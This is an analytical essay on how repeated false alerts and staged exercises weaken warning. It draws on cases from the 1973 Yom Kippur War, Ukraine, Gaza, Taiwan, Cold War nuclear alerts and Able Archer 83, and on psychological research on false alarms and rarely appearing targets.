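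The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the Concept as an ordinary working assumption that turned out to be wrong. Analysts need such assumptions, and this one rested on good information about what Egypt had once planned. But Zeira did not give it up when the evidence changed. Brookings contrasts him with Aharon Yariv, who headed military intelligence in 1967. Yariv had assumed that Egypt was too busy with a war in Yemen to fight Israel, but he changed his assessment within days when he saw how Egypt had deployed its air force.

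### Those whom the false alarms did not fool

On 31 May 1973, about two weeks after the expected date of the attack had passed, the State Department's intelligence bureau sent its superiors a memorandum that put the chance of war by autumn at better than even. Roger Merrick, who wrote it, reasoned that diplomacy had given Sadat nothing, that he had run out of political alternatives, and that his forces were in place without having caused great alarm. The National Security Archive (2013) published the memorandum after a fifteen-year search.

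Merrick based his estimate on Egypt's incentives, which did not change when a predicted attack date in May proved false. A prior based on an opponent's reasons for attacking is harder to lower with exercises than one based on how often exercises have ended peacefully. But this is one memorandum by an analyst who did not have to pay for a mobilisation, and one war cannot show that "better than even" was the right figure. The department's Middle East specialists disagreed with him all summer.

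Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, finds that British and American analysts generally understood Sadat's intentions well. They saw that a limited success would be enough for him and that he might have no other option. But they underestimated what his army could do, so they did not take his intentions seriously enough. Israeli intelligence is usually criticized for nearly the opposite mistake, watching Egypt's capabilities and neglecting its aims.

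The allies' estimates were not independent of Israel's. Rezk describes a British general who dismissed a young colonel's prediction of an Egyptian attack because the Israelis insisted that their canal defences were impregnable. Ray Cline, whose bureau had issued the May memorandum, said after the war began that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves". Agreement among the three governments was therefore little stronger evidence than one government's estimate, just as a second missile sensor adds little if one cause can fool both.

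### Did Egypt mean to dull Israel's response?

Egypt certainly planned the deception of autumn 1973, but it is less clear that it planned the years of false alerts. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* claims that it did, and that the manoeuvres were meant to force Israel onto alert periodically until its commanders grew used to them. According to this account, the manoeuvres also tested Egypt's own officers and measured how fast Israel reacted, which would have been useful to an attacker who needed to outpace Israel's mobilisation.

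The claim appears in an Egyptian outlet fifty years after a war that Egypt remembers as a triumph, and by then a lucky result could easily have come to look planned. The exercises began in 1968, two years before Sadat became president and four before he chose the limited war, so the early ones cannot have been cover for it, though Egypt may have noticed later that its routine was useful. *Strategic Deception in 1973 War* notes that the planning of the deception remains unclear because archival sources are lacking, and that some writers give deception only a minor role in Egypt's plans.

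In October, Egypt succeeded with measures meant to cause no alarm at all, which is also a different method from getting Israel used to alerts. To dull a defender with alerts, an attacker must first alarm it, and each alarm risks a mobilisation that ruins the attack. Egypt had a strong reason to avoid causing alarm after Blue-White, because Israel had just shown that it would respond to open preparations.

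### Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia also used exercises to explain its troop movements. In March and April 2021 it massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine, by Western and Ukrainian officials' estimates. On 22 April the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the deployment a successful readiness check and ordered the troops back to their bases. One army left its heavy equipment near Voronezh, within reach of Ukraine, officially for an exercise in the autumn. American officials estimated in early May that some 80,000 troops were still in the area. The withdrawal ended the crisis but left part of the next build-up in place.

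The forces grew again from the autumn. In February 2022 Russia held a large exercise in Belarus, north of Kyiv, which was supposed to end on the 20th. On 15 February the Russian defence ministry announced that some units elsewhere were returning to base, and it released film of departing tanks. The next day an American official called the claim false and said up to 7,000 more troops had arrived. On the 20th Belarus announced that the exercise would continue, and Russia invaded four days later.

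Egypt made a similar gesture in 1973, but it actually released reservists it could spare. Russia only announced a withdrawal, which satellites could check. The announcement may have encouraged people who already hoped for peace, but it had little effect on the United States.

The American and Ukrainian governments could see much the same troops but reached different public conclusions. By late 2021 the United States was warning its allies of a large invasion. In late January 2022 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, saw little new compared with the previous spring, apart from the deployment to Belarus. Ukraine had already seen a similar buildup end without an invasion during the false alert of 2021.

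The United States had seen the same precedent as Ukraine, so the precedent cannot fully explain why Ukrainian officials were less alarmed. American officials also had intelligence about Russian war plans, which made the troop movements more alarming to them. They shared part of it, but Ukrainians had less reason to trust conclusions whose sources they could not examine. Ukraine had also been at war with Russian-backed forces since 2014 and had seen many threatening deployments. Its officials, like some European governments, argued that the force was too small to conquer and hold so large a country. They were largely right about that, but Russia attacked anyway. Israel had made the same inference about Egypt in 1973, that an enemy unable to win would not start a war.

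Public statements are also a poor measure of what the Ukrainian leadership believed. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming the economy. He told the *Washington Post* that August that open warnings of invasion would have cost the country $7 billion a month from the previous October. A leader who expects an attack may still deny it if the alarm would do that much damage. The armed forces moved aircraft and air defences shortly before the invasion, so at least some commanders took the danger seriously. Ukraine ordered full mobilisation only after the invasion began.

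No public document shows that Russia staged the spring build-up to weaken the response to a later one. Russia may have been trying to frighten Kyiv and get Washington's attention, or it may have been rehearsing. President Biden did offer Vladimir Putin a summit during the crisis. Either purpose would have produced the same false alert and given Ukrainians the same precedent to remember in January.

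### Gaza, 2023

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is often compared with the war that began on 6 October 1973. In early 2025, the Israeli army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published summaries of their inquiries into their own failures. A panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman later judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate.

The Israeli army found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. At worst, it expected a raid through a few points in the border fence. It had obtained a Hamas plan for a much larger assault, but officers treated it as an ambition that Hamas could not carry out. As in 1973, a judgement about the enemy's capability kept Israel's assumed probability of attack low.

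During the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The army and the Shin Bet have said that similar activations had happened before and no attack had followed. Senior officers conferred in the early hours and considered explanations such as an exercise. The Shin Bet sent a small team south in case of a limited infiltration, but the army did not put the whole border on alert. The assault began at about half past six.

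The earlier activations made the signal weaker evidence of an attack, and officers were right to take that into account. But waking the border garrisons for one night would have caused little disruption, and it was worth doing even if an attack remained unlikely. The inquiries describe officers who were looking for a more certain warning than they needed to make that decision.

The published summaries do not establish that Hamas activated the cards on those earlier occasions to accustom Israel to the signal. It may have been preparing for attacks it then put off, or testing equipment. Hamas's restraint, which is closer to waiting for calm than to staging alerts, is easier to connect with the surprise. Hamas stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023, and Israeli officials took this as evidence that it was deterred.

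### Taiwan

The alerts around Taiwan are far more frequent, and nobody knows how they will end. Taiwan's defence ministry began publishing daily reports of Chinese military flights in September 2020. Most concern the air defence identification zone, an area beyond Taiwan's airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. The reports add up to about 380 flights into the zone in 2020, more than 900 in 2021, around 1,700 in each of the next two years, and over 3,000 in each of 2024 and 2025. China has also held large named exercises around the island since August 2022, and has announced some of them only as they began.

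In December 2024 Taiwan reported about 90 Chinese naval and coast guard ships in nearby waters, one of the largest deployments in decades. China had not announced an exercise. Its defence ministry neither confirmed nor denied one, and said China would decide for itself whether and when to hold exercises. Without a named exercise, Taiwan could not easily compare the deployment with a declared plan. But this silence also has a disadvantage for an attacker, because the defender has no published end date to trust.

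Beijing describes the exercises as warnings to supporters of Taiwanese independence and to the foreign governments that help them. It regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it considers the flights a lawful defence of sovereignty and denies that the median line, the informal boundary down the middle of the strait, exists. It has not said that it wants to exhaust Taiwan's pilots or make their commanders inattentive, but the flights would have both effects even if Beijing intended only a political message. They also give Chinese crews practice near the island.

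Taiwan's defence minister warned in February 2026 against growing numb to the activity, and in June he said that warning time was getting shorter. Numbness weakens the response to a given warning, whereas shorter warning time may make even a full response late. Frequent operations near the island can numb the defender and also shorten warning time, because ships and aircraft that are already close need less time to attack. The minister's statements show that the government worries about numbness, but not how severe it is, and a minister who needs support for defence spending has reason to stress the threat.

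In October 2020 Taiwan's defence minister told parliament that sending aircraft to meet Chinese flights had cost NT$25.5 billion that year, nearly US$900 million. In March 2021 the ministry disclosed that it no longer sent fighters to meet every flight and often tracked the intruders with ground-based missile units instead. This made each alert cheaper without requiring anyone to believe that an attack had become less likely. In the inspection game, a lower cost of readiness reduces the rate of attack, so the change was sensible as long as missile crews watch as carefully as pilots did.

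Taiwan also changed its policy on when to shoot. It had promised not to fire first, but in October 2022 the defence minister said that a Chinese military aircraft entering Taiwan's territorial airspace would now count as a first strike. Because the boundary is fixed, Chinese pilots cannot shift it by repeatedly approaching and turning back. They can still fly just outside it every day and shorten the time Taiwan would have to respond after a crossing.

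Taiwan's forces now also practise for a Chinese exercise that turns into an attack. In a report to parliament in December 2025, the defence ministry said that if China attacked suddenly, units would carry out their missions without waiting for orders. This lets units respond even if headquarters hesitates because many earlier alerts were false. But more people must then judge whether an attack has begun, each with less information than headquarters has, and a local commander who mistakes an exercise for an attack could start a war. The rule is therefore safer if units may disperse and take cover on weak evidence but need much stronger evidence to fire.

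### What four cases can establish

Case histories are good evidence of how alerts lose their force. Minutes and memoirs record that Israeli officers attributed Egypt's bridging equipment to an exercise, and that a Ukrainian minister compared Russia's winter buildup with the one the previous spring. They often record the costs of alerts too. The attacker's intent is harder to establish without its files, and even Egypt's remain closed.

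Like Whaley's battles, these cases cannot show how often the method works, because writers picked three of them after a surprise had made them famous, and the fourth, Taiwan, has no outcome yet. No one can rerun October 1973 without the Tahrir exercises, either. The nearest substitute is to compare two fronts or two governments that faced the same enemy, but in each comparison the sides differed in more than their experience of false alerts.

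The defenders in these cases were also deciding whether to mobilise, disperse or wake a garrison. They could reverse any of these steps, but a missile launch is irreversible, so in missile warning the advice to act early on weak evidence applies only to protective measures. Low estimates of the chance of attack would probably persist in missile warning as they did in these cases. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence had months to reconsider its estimate and gave it up ten hours before the attack, while a missile crew would have only minutes.

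## Nuclear alerts staged to be seen

Egypt in 1973 and Russia in 2022 wanted their neighbours to see their preparations for war as routine. A nuclear power that deliberately shows an opponent its forces on alert usually wants to threaten that opponent. It is hard to establish how the opponent's warning service interpreted such an alert, because many of the records that would show this are in closed archives in Moscow.

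### October 1969

From 13 to 30 October 1969 the United States secretly raised the readiness of its nuclear forces around the world. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes the operation from declassified files. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, stopped training flights and put more aircraft on ground alert. The navy had orders to keep as many missile submarines at sea as it could, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. Late in the month the command ordered nuclear-armed bombers to fly circuits over eastern Alaska.

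President Richard Nixon ordered the alert, most likely because of the Vietnam War. He wanted Moscow, which armed North Vietnam, to pressure the North to make concessions at the Paris peace talks. His "madman theory" held that opponents would give in if they thought he might do anything. Nixon had been vice-president under Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear threat to China had helped end the Korean War. Burr and Kimball (2015) report that State Department staff later searched the files and found no record of such a specific threat.

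Nixon had already tried a ruse that year. In the spring and summer the navy practised laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade of Haiphong, its main port. When this failed, the White House threatened severe measures after 1 November and planned to mine and bomb the north. Nixon dropped that plan in October and ordered the alert instead.

State Department historians had full access to the classified record but could not confirm Nixon's motive for the 1969 alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that they also considered whether he wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. U.S. officials took that danger seriously, and the CIA had polled its senior analysts about it at the end of August.

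On either explanation, Nixon wanted to change Moscow's estimate of what he would do about a third country, not to make the Soviet Union expect an attack on itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) therefore told the Strategic Air Command that its actions should be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. These requirements conflict. An action looks unthreatening when states often take it without attacking anyone, and its likelihood ratio is then close to 1. If halting training flights is twice as likely before an attack as otherwise, a Soviet analyst who put the chance of attack at 1 in 10,000 would have raised it to about 1 in 5,000, which is too small a change to frighten anyone into helping with Vietnam. Shadowing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong was one of the few measures that pointed to Vietnam.

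The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (27 October 1969) reviewed Soviet and Chinese moves that might have been responses to the tests. The analysts thought only one activity was clearly related to them, and censors removed its description from the released copy. The other moves had better explanations. Two Soviet ships had turned back in the Red Sea, for example, but a better explanation was the presence of three American ships off Somalia, where an assassination and a coup had just taken place. The analysts saw no general alert and no "acute concern" in Moscow. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had reported five days earlier that the Soviet navy had noticed the American ships, but it could have noticed a few ships without recognising a worldwide nuclear alert.

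Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had been pressing Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, for help on Vietnam. According to Burr and Kimball, Dobrynin consistently objected to tying progress on other issues to the war. When he asked to see the president during the alert, Kissinger still hoped this meant a "big break" on Vietnam. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that Moscow did not change its Vietnam policy and may have thought Nixon was bluffing. Kissinger had wanted a reaction and read too much into an ordinary diplomatic request.

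In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judge the operation dangerous as well as ineffective. They also find that commanders resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously than the White House intended when this suited their own organisations. A Soviet analyst who noticed an odd pattern would have learned as much about the commanders' habits as about Nixon's intentions.

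Soviet leaders did notice an American alert four years later. On the night of 24 October 1973, near the end of the Middle East war, the United States raised the readiness of its forces worldwide to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's wartime meetings, recalled that the leaders were angry and puzzled but decided not to respond. They evidently took the alert as a political message, because leaders who expected an attack would hardly have left their own forces as they were.

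### Probing flights, 1981–83

Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, American aircraft and ships began to test Soviet defences more aggressively. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, drew on former officials' accounts of these operations for a study released in 1997. Bombers flew over the North Pole towards Soviet airspace, and fighter-bombers approached the Asian and European borders. Several flights might take place in one week and then none for a while, because irregular timing was more unsettling. In April 1983 three aircraft carriers exercised in the North Pacific, and navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils.

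The purpose of the flights was to find gaps in Soviet defences and make Moscow less sure of itself. An opponent who wanted to make the radar crews less alert would have done better to fly at the same hour every week, so that the crews got used to the flights.

The overflight seems to have made Soviet air defence readier to shoot. Pilots in the region later recalled that their superiors had reprimanded them for letting the intruders go. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, quotes the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, telling the chief of East Germany's Stasi that the Soviet authorities had been certain it was a spy plane. The airliner might have been shot down even without the April overflight. But if the reprimands did contribute,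 a show of force helped cause a disaster by lowering the Soviet threshold for shooting, which didn't require anyone to believe that war was closer. In November the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed.

### RYaN and the demand for alarming reports

The KGB feared a surprise nuclear attack and set up a programme to detect preparations for one. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad would look for warning signs, and a computer in Moscow would weigh them together. The heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services discussed cooperation in May 1982, and some KGB posts received preliminary instructions in February 1983. The signs included troop movements and extra maintenance on missiles, as well as full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list, completed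 in 1986, had 292 items.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, described a related computer model. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the model to 1979, and Business Insider quotes the board's figure of more than 40,000 weighted elements. The model compared Soviet and American strength, on the theory that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. It therefore provided a prior, while the list of signs supplied current evidence. Its weakness was that any American build-up raised the estimated danger, whatever its purpose. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, distinguished strength from intent, telling the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a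 war".

A fixed list of indicators encourages alarming reports because officers know what they are expected to find. They report full car parks and leave out the empty ones, so headquarters never learns how often car parks fill up for ordinary reasons. An officer risks much less by sending a false report than by missing a real sign, which may end his career. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said that posts had to send alarming information even when they did not believe it. A passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum implies that officers had been counting cars and inventing facts. Headquarters then received reports that matched its fears and asked for more, which the advisory board called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

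Suppose a sign appears in 50% of months with attack preparations and 5% of months without, giving it a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that officers who see nothing report the sign anyway half the time. Headquarters will then get a report in 75% of months with preparations and about 53% of months without, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4. If the prior probability of preparations is 1 in 10,000, three independent reports should raise it only to about 0.03%. If headquarters still multiplies the odds by 10 for each report, it will estimate the probability at 9%.

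Anyone who knows the list can exploit this. An opponent who wants to make the defender easier to alarm can organise a blood drive and fill some car parks, and one who is preparing an attack can avoid the listed signs. Gordievsky smuggled RYaN documents to the West, so the Soviet Union's opponents obtained part of the list.

Miles doubts that RYaN influenced Soviet leaders much in 1983. He found that it was still a research project, and that Kryuchkov told the Stasi a month before the Able Archer exercise that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time. A senior party official later pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese for Soviet missiles, and saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. The board, by contrast, wrote that Soviet leaders depended heavily on a computer model.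 Both accounts could be partly right, because a model that compared the two sides' strength could have been in use before the system for weighing warning signs was ready.

### How alarmed was Moscow by Able Archer 83?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. The White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of it to show that it was only a rehearsal, but parts of it still looked realistic. The National Security Archive reports that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

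The belief that Soviet leaders nearly went to war over the exercise began with Gordievsky. He recalled a telegram from KGB headquarters, sent on 8 or 9 November, that treated an alert at American bases as possible preparation for a first strike. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* also lists several military signs from the advisory board's report. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, flew an unusual number of reconnaissance missions and suspended air traffic. The board thought Soviet commanders might have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though it found the depth of their concern hard to judge.

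Miles answers that nobody has found the telegram and that most later accounts depend on Gordievsky's memory. The East German military knew the exercise's scenario in advance. Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's best spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet officers also monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. These sources could show that NATO was not preparing to attack, which RYaN's list was badly suited to do. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the matter had never reached the Politburo.

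The date the Warsaw Pact alert ended would be useful evidence. According to Miles, it ended on 9 November, just as the scenario moved to nuclear use. Commanders who feared a hidden attack would hardly have relaxed then. In The Week's list, the alert ended with the exercise, which would fit either view.

Miles has the better evidence on whether Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, though it is incomplete because the KGB's files are closed and retired officers had reasons to deny a panic. The other side has narrowed its claim. The National Security Archive (2018), which has published many of the papers on the scare, finds no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch but holds that the confrontation raised the risk of war through miscalculation. According to a CIA study reprinted in *La « 1983 Soviet War Scare » vue par la CIA (II)*, the fears behind RYaN were genuine, if exaggerated. Soviet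 leaders may have assumed a higher rate of attack throughout the early 1980s and not raised it further in response to a familiar exercise.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but asks how good a test of nuclear stability Able Archer was, given that Soviet observers knew it was an exercise. He thinks a false alarm on 26 September 1983 may reveal more. A Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Miles takes this as proof that commanders did not seriously expect an attack. They may equally have distrusted a system that was only a year old. Either a low prior for an attack or a low likelihood ratio for the satellite report would have led them to dismiss the alarm, so the episode cannot show which one did.

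American officials in turn had to interpret the Soviet alert. Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in reply. According to the advisory board's report, as quoted by the National Security Archive, such restraint helped reduce the risk. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war, and its drafter later said they had just been "rattling their pots and pans". Reagan came to believe the fear was real, and according to Torigian, this was one reason he sought steadier relations. A display of alarm can therefore influence an opponent whether or not it is sincere.

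### Russia's "special regime", February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin ordered his deterrent forces on television onto a "special regime of combat duty", a phrase that did not match any alert level known abroad. The next day his defence minister reported that command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and long-range aviation had begun working with extra staff. A senior Pentagon official said the United States had seen no noticeable movement of Russian nuclear forces. In March the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, told senators there had been no force-wide changes beyond those in earlier periods of tension. The United States did not change its alert level and postponed a missile test.

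Putin probably gave the order to keep NATO out of the war, and it seems to have had little effect on the American estimate of how likely a nuclear attack was. American officials became far more worried that autumn, when Russia's army was in retreat and intelligence reportedly showed Russian commanders discussing nuclear use. William Burns, then CIA director, later said there had been a genuine risk. Defeat gave Russia a stronger motive to use a nuclear weapon. Private discussions are also harder to stage than a televised order, which a government can give just as easily when it is bluffing.

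Russian officials went on making nuclear threats, and many Western commentators came to argue that repetition had weakened them. Western governments supplied Ukraine with rocket artillery in 2022, tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine that month but did not use a nuclear weapon.

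That record shows that the threats did not stop the deliveries, though they may have delayed them. It shows even less about Putin's most important threat, which was against direct intervention. NATO never sent troops to fight, so he never had to carry out that threat or back down. A Western government that took each quiet month as proof of a bluff would be misreading it, much as a defender may misread the years in which a patient attacker had no reason to act.

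*The Missiles of 1962* mentions reports that the United States installed radiation sensors to detect nuclear use in Ukraine, a month after Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station warheads in Belarus. It makes sense for a defender to discount speeches while still watching for real preparations, but it risks discounting the movement of warheads too. Russia may also have to do something more alarming each time it wants the West to take notice.

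### Alerts meant to dull warning

As far as released papers show, none of these alerts was an attempt to make the opponent discount the warning signs of a coming nuclear strike. The Soviet Union used exercises in 1968 as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia, but that was a conventional invasion of an ally.

The closest parallel comes from the bombing of Hiroshima. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found in 1946 that people there had grown indifferent to small groups of planes and had not taken shelter when the bomber arrived, about 45 minutes after an all-clear. According to some accounts of the bomber unit, its earlier practice raids were partly meant to accustom the Japanese to small formations, though training the crews would have been reason enough to fly them. These flights were not nuclear alerts, and Japan did not know that the atomic bomb existed.

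No state has made a nuclear attack since 1945, so any alerts staged since then to dull an opponent's warning would have been preparation for a strike that never came. Only the government's own plans could prove that purpose, and even those might not record it. The 1969 alert stayed out of the press until 1983, and researchers who requested the main file in 1994 waited eight years for it. The State Department's historians called the alert a "special documentary challenge". Wheeler complained that he did not know its objectives, so his papers would have described a readiness test whatever Nixon had in mind. A government trying to dull an opponent's warning would have even more reason for secrecy, because disclosure would ruin the method. If such a campaign had even a one in five chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a documented case would lower the odds that one took place by only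 a fifth.

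## Experiments with people: false alarms, rare targets and strategic opponents

The case histories cannot isolate the effect of false alarms on people, because every defender also held a theory about its enemy. In a laboratory, experimenters can give similar groups different numbers of false alarms and compare their responses. But the participants are usually students, who lose at most a few points or coins for missing an alarm.

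### Cancelled threats and unreliable alarms

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) created false alarms by warning volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelling it. When he threatened them again, they were less afraid, which he took as a loss of credibility. He also varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and studied people who could protect themselves but had little time to do so. In one set of experiments he tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarm. This is a natural remedy when the cause is a faulty component, but it is riskier against an opponent who stages alerts, because the opponent wants the defender to accept the explanation that "it was only an exercise".

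*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) directly measured how people respond to alarms, which can differ from how afraid they are. About 90% of subjects responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or none.

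Matching, which means answering the same share of alarms as are real, is inefficient when all alarms look alike. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and the loss is 1 for answering any alarm and 20 for ignoring a real one. The average loss per alarm is then 1 for answering every alarm, 2 for ignoring them all, and 1.9 for answering a random tenth.

If a crew matches, each extra staged alert slightly lowers the share of alarms it answers, so an opponent can weaken the response without knowing the crew's threshold. In the earlier example, where staged alerts cut the share of true alarms from 9% to 0.9%, a crew that matched would go from answering 9% of real attacks to 0.9%. It is less clear whether people still match when fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true.

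Later laboratory experiments suggest that letting people check the data behind an alarm is a partial remedy. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left many unanswered, but far fewer did so when they could check the data. This helped even when checking took effort, though the benefit depended on how busy participants were with other tasks. A missile crew can compare sensors on a quiet night but will have less attention to spare in a crisis, when an opponent is most likely to want the crew to ignore or believe an alarm.

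A detector that gives many false alarms usually misses little, so people can trust its silence more than its alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a task that resembled flying and an alert that warned of nearby aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots obeyed it less but did better at the flying task. They probably stopped watching for traffic themselves, because the alert rarely missed any. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in the same year that false alarms can also damage trust in a detector's silence. If a warning crew does rely on a sensitive detector to keep watch, an opponent who evades it will meet no second line of defence.

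Missile warnings would be hard to trust even without an opponent, because most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that people responded more slowly as the share of true warnings fell. A delay of even a few seconds could matter to a missile crew.

### Controllers, tornadoes and a false missile alert

Warning fatigue is harder to find among people at work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft coming too close together, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, and aircraft there did not actually come too close more often.

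Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic and did not depend on the alert to detect conflicts. Missile crews can see nothing without their sensors, so the students in the laboratory, who often had only the alarm to go on, may be a better guide to missile crews than experienced controllers are. The controllers' alerts were also true about half the time, far more often than missile warnings are.

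Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they could have counted a true alert as a nuisance if a tired controller wrongly ignored it. The figures therefore can't be used to tell whether controllers ignored alerts because of fatigue or good judgement.

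Among air traffic systems, one that covers upper airspace in West Africa has the record closest to that of missile warning. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), it produced 315 conflict alerts in eleven months, and experts classified 313 of them as false. Two true alerts are too few to show whether the false ones had weakened the controllers' response. For the same reason, researchers could not measure warning fatigue from the records of a missile warning centre.

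Researchers disagree about whether false tornado warnings make people less likely to protect themselves. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings become less effective at prompting people to act in advance when a hazard has many false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to protect themselves, although they could not tell how high their county's rate was. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found in 2019 that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action.

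People in both surveys misjudged the local rate, so they can't have been deliberately matching their response to it. False alarms may have left a vague impression, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

A single false alarm can also make people more anxious. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Jones and colleagues studied more than a million tweets by probable residents and found that the fear could persist after the correction, according to UC Irvine. This does not contradict Breznitz, who measured fear of a repeated threat, because Hawaii had no second missile alert that could show whether residents would take it less seriously.

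### Targets that hardly ever appear

A defender can also miss attacks because they are rare, even without false alarms. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that was not there.

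An observer using Bayes' rule would show part of this rare-target effect. Suppose an observer forms an impression of how likely each display is to contain a target, and a target raises this impression by three standard deviations on average. The table compares Wolfe's observers with an ideal observer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally.

| Displays with a target | Misses by Wolfe's observers | Misses by the ideal observer |
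|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

People reacted to rarity less than this ideal observer would. But a missed knife or tumour is much worse than a needless second look, so a good screener should not weigh the two mistakes equally. According to Wolfe in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people have little voluntary control over how rarity affects them, and telling themselves the target is important doesn't help much. Rewards help somewhat, but when reward and frequency favoured different targets in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, frequency had the stronger influence.

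People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, so they may never look at the one that is there. Some misses happen because people press "absent" too quickly after many displays without a target, and they catch these mistakes if they can correct their last answer.

Professionals are also affected. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The effect may be stronger at frequencies below those in Wolfe's experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items.

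Attacks are rarer still, but a missile crew's task differs from searching cluttered pictures because computers pick out the hot exhaust and alert the crew. A launch is also brief, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people also detected rare signals less often in older experiments with brief signals, so the difference in timing does not remove the problem.

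Missile crews also see many rockets, since countries now make more than 200 space launches a year besides missile tests, but they almost never see a launch that is part of an attack. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* suggests that the frequent launches may not keep crews alert for the rare one. Observers in the study looked for two kinds of target and were more likely to miss the rarer kind, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. Adding unimportant targets was not a good remedy. An opponent might therefore benefit from this effect if its attack looked unlike any usual launch, although a large salvo would be hard to overlook.

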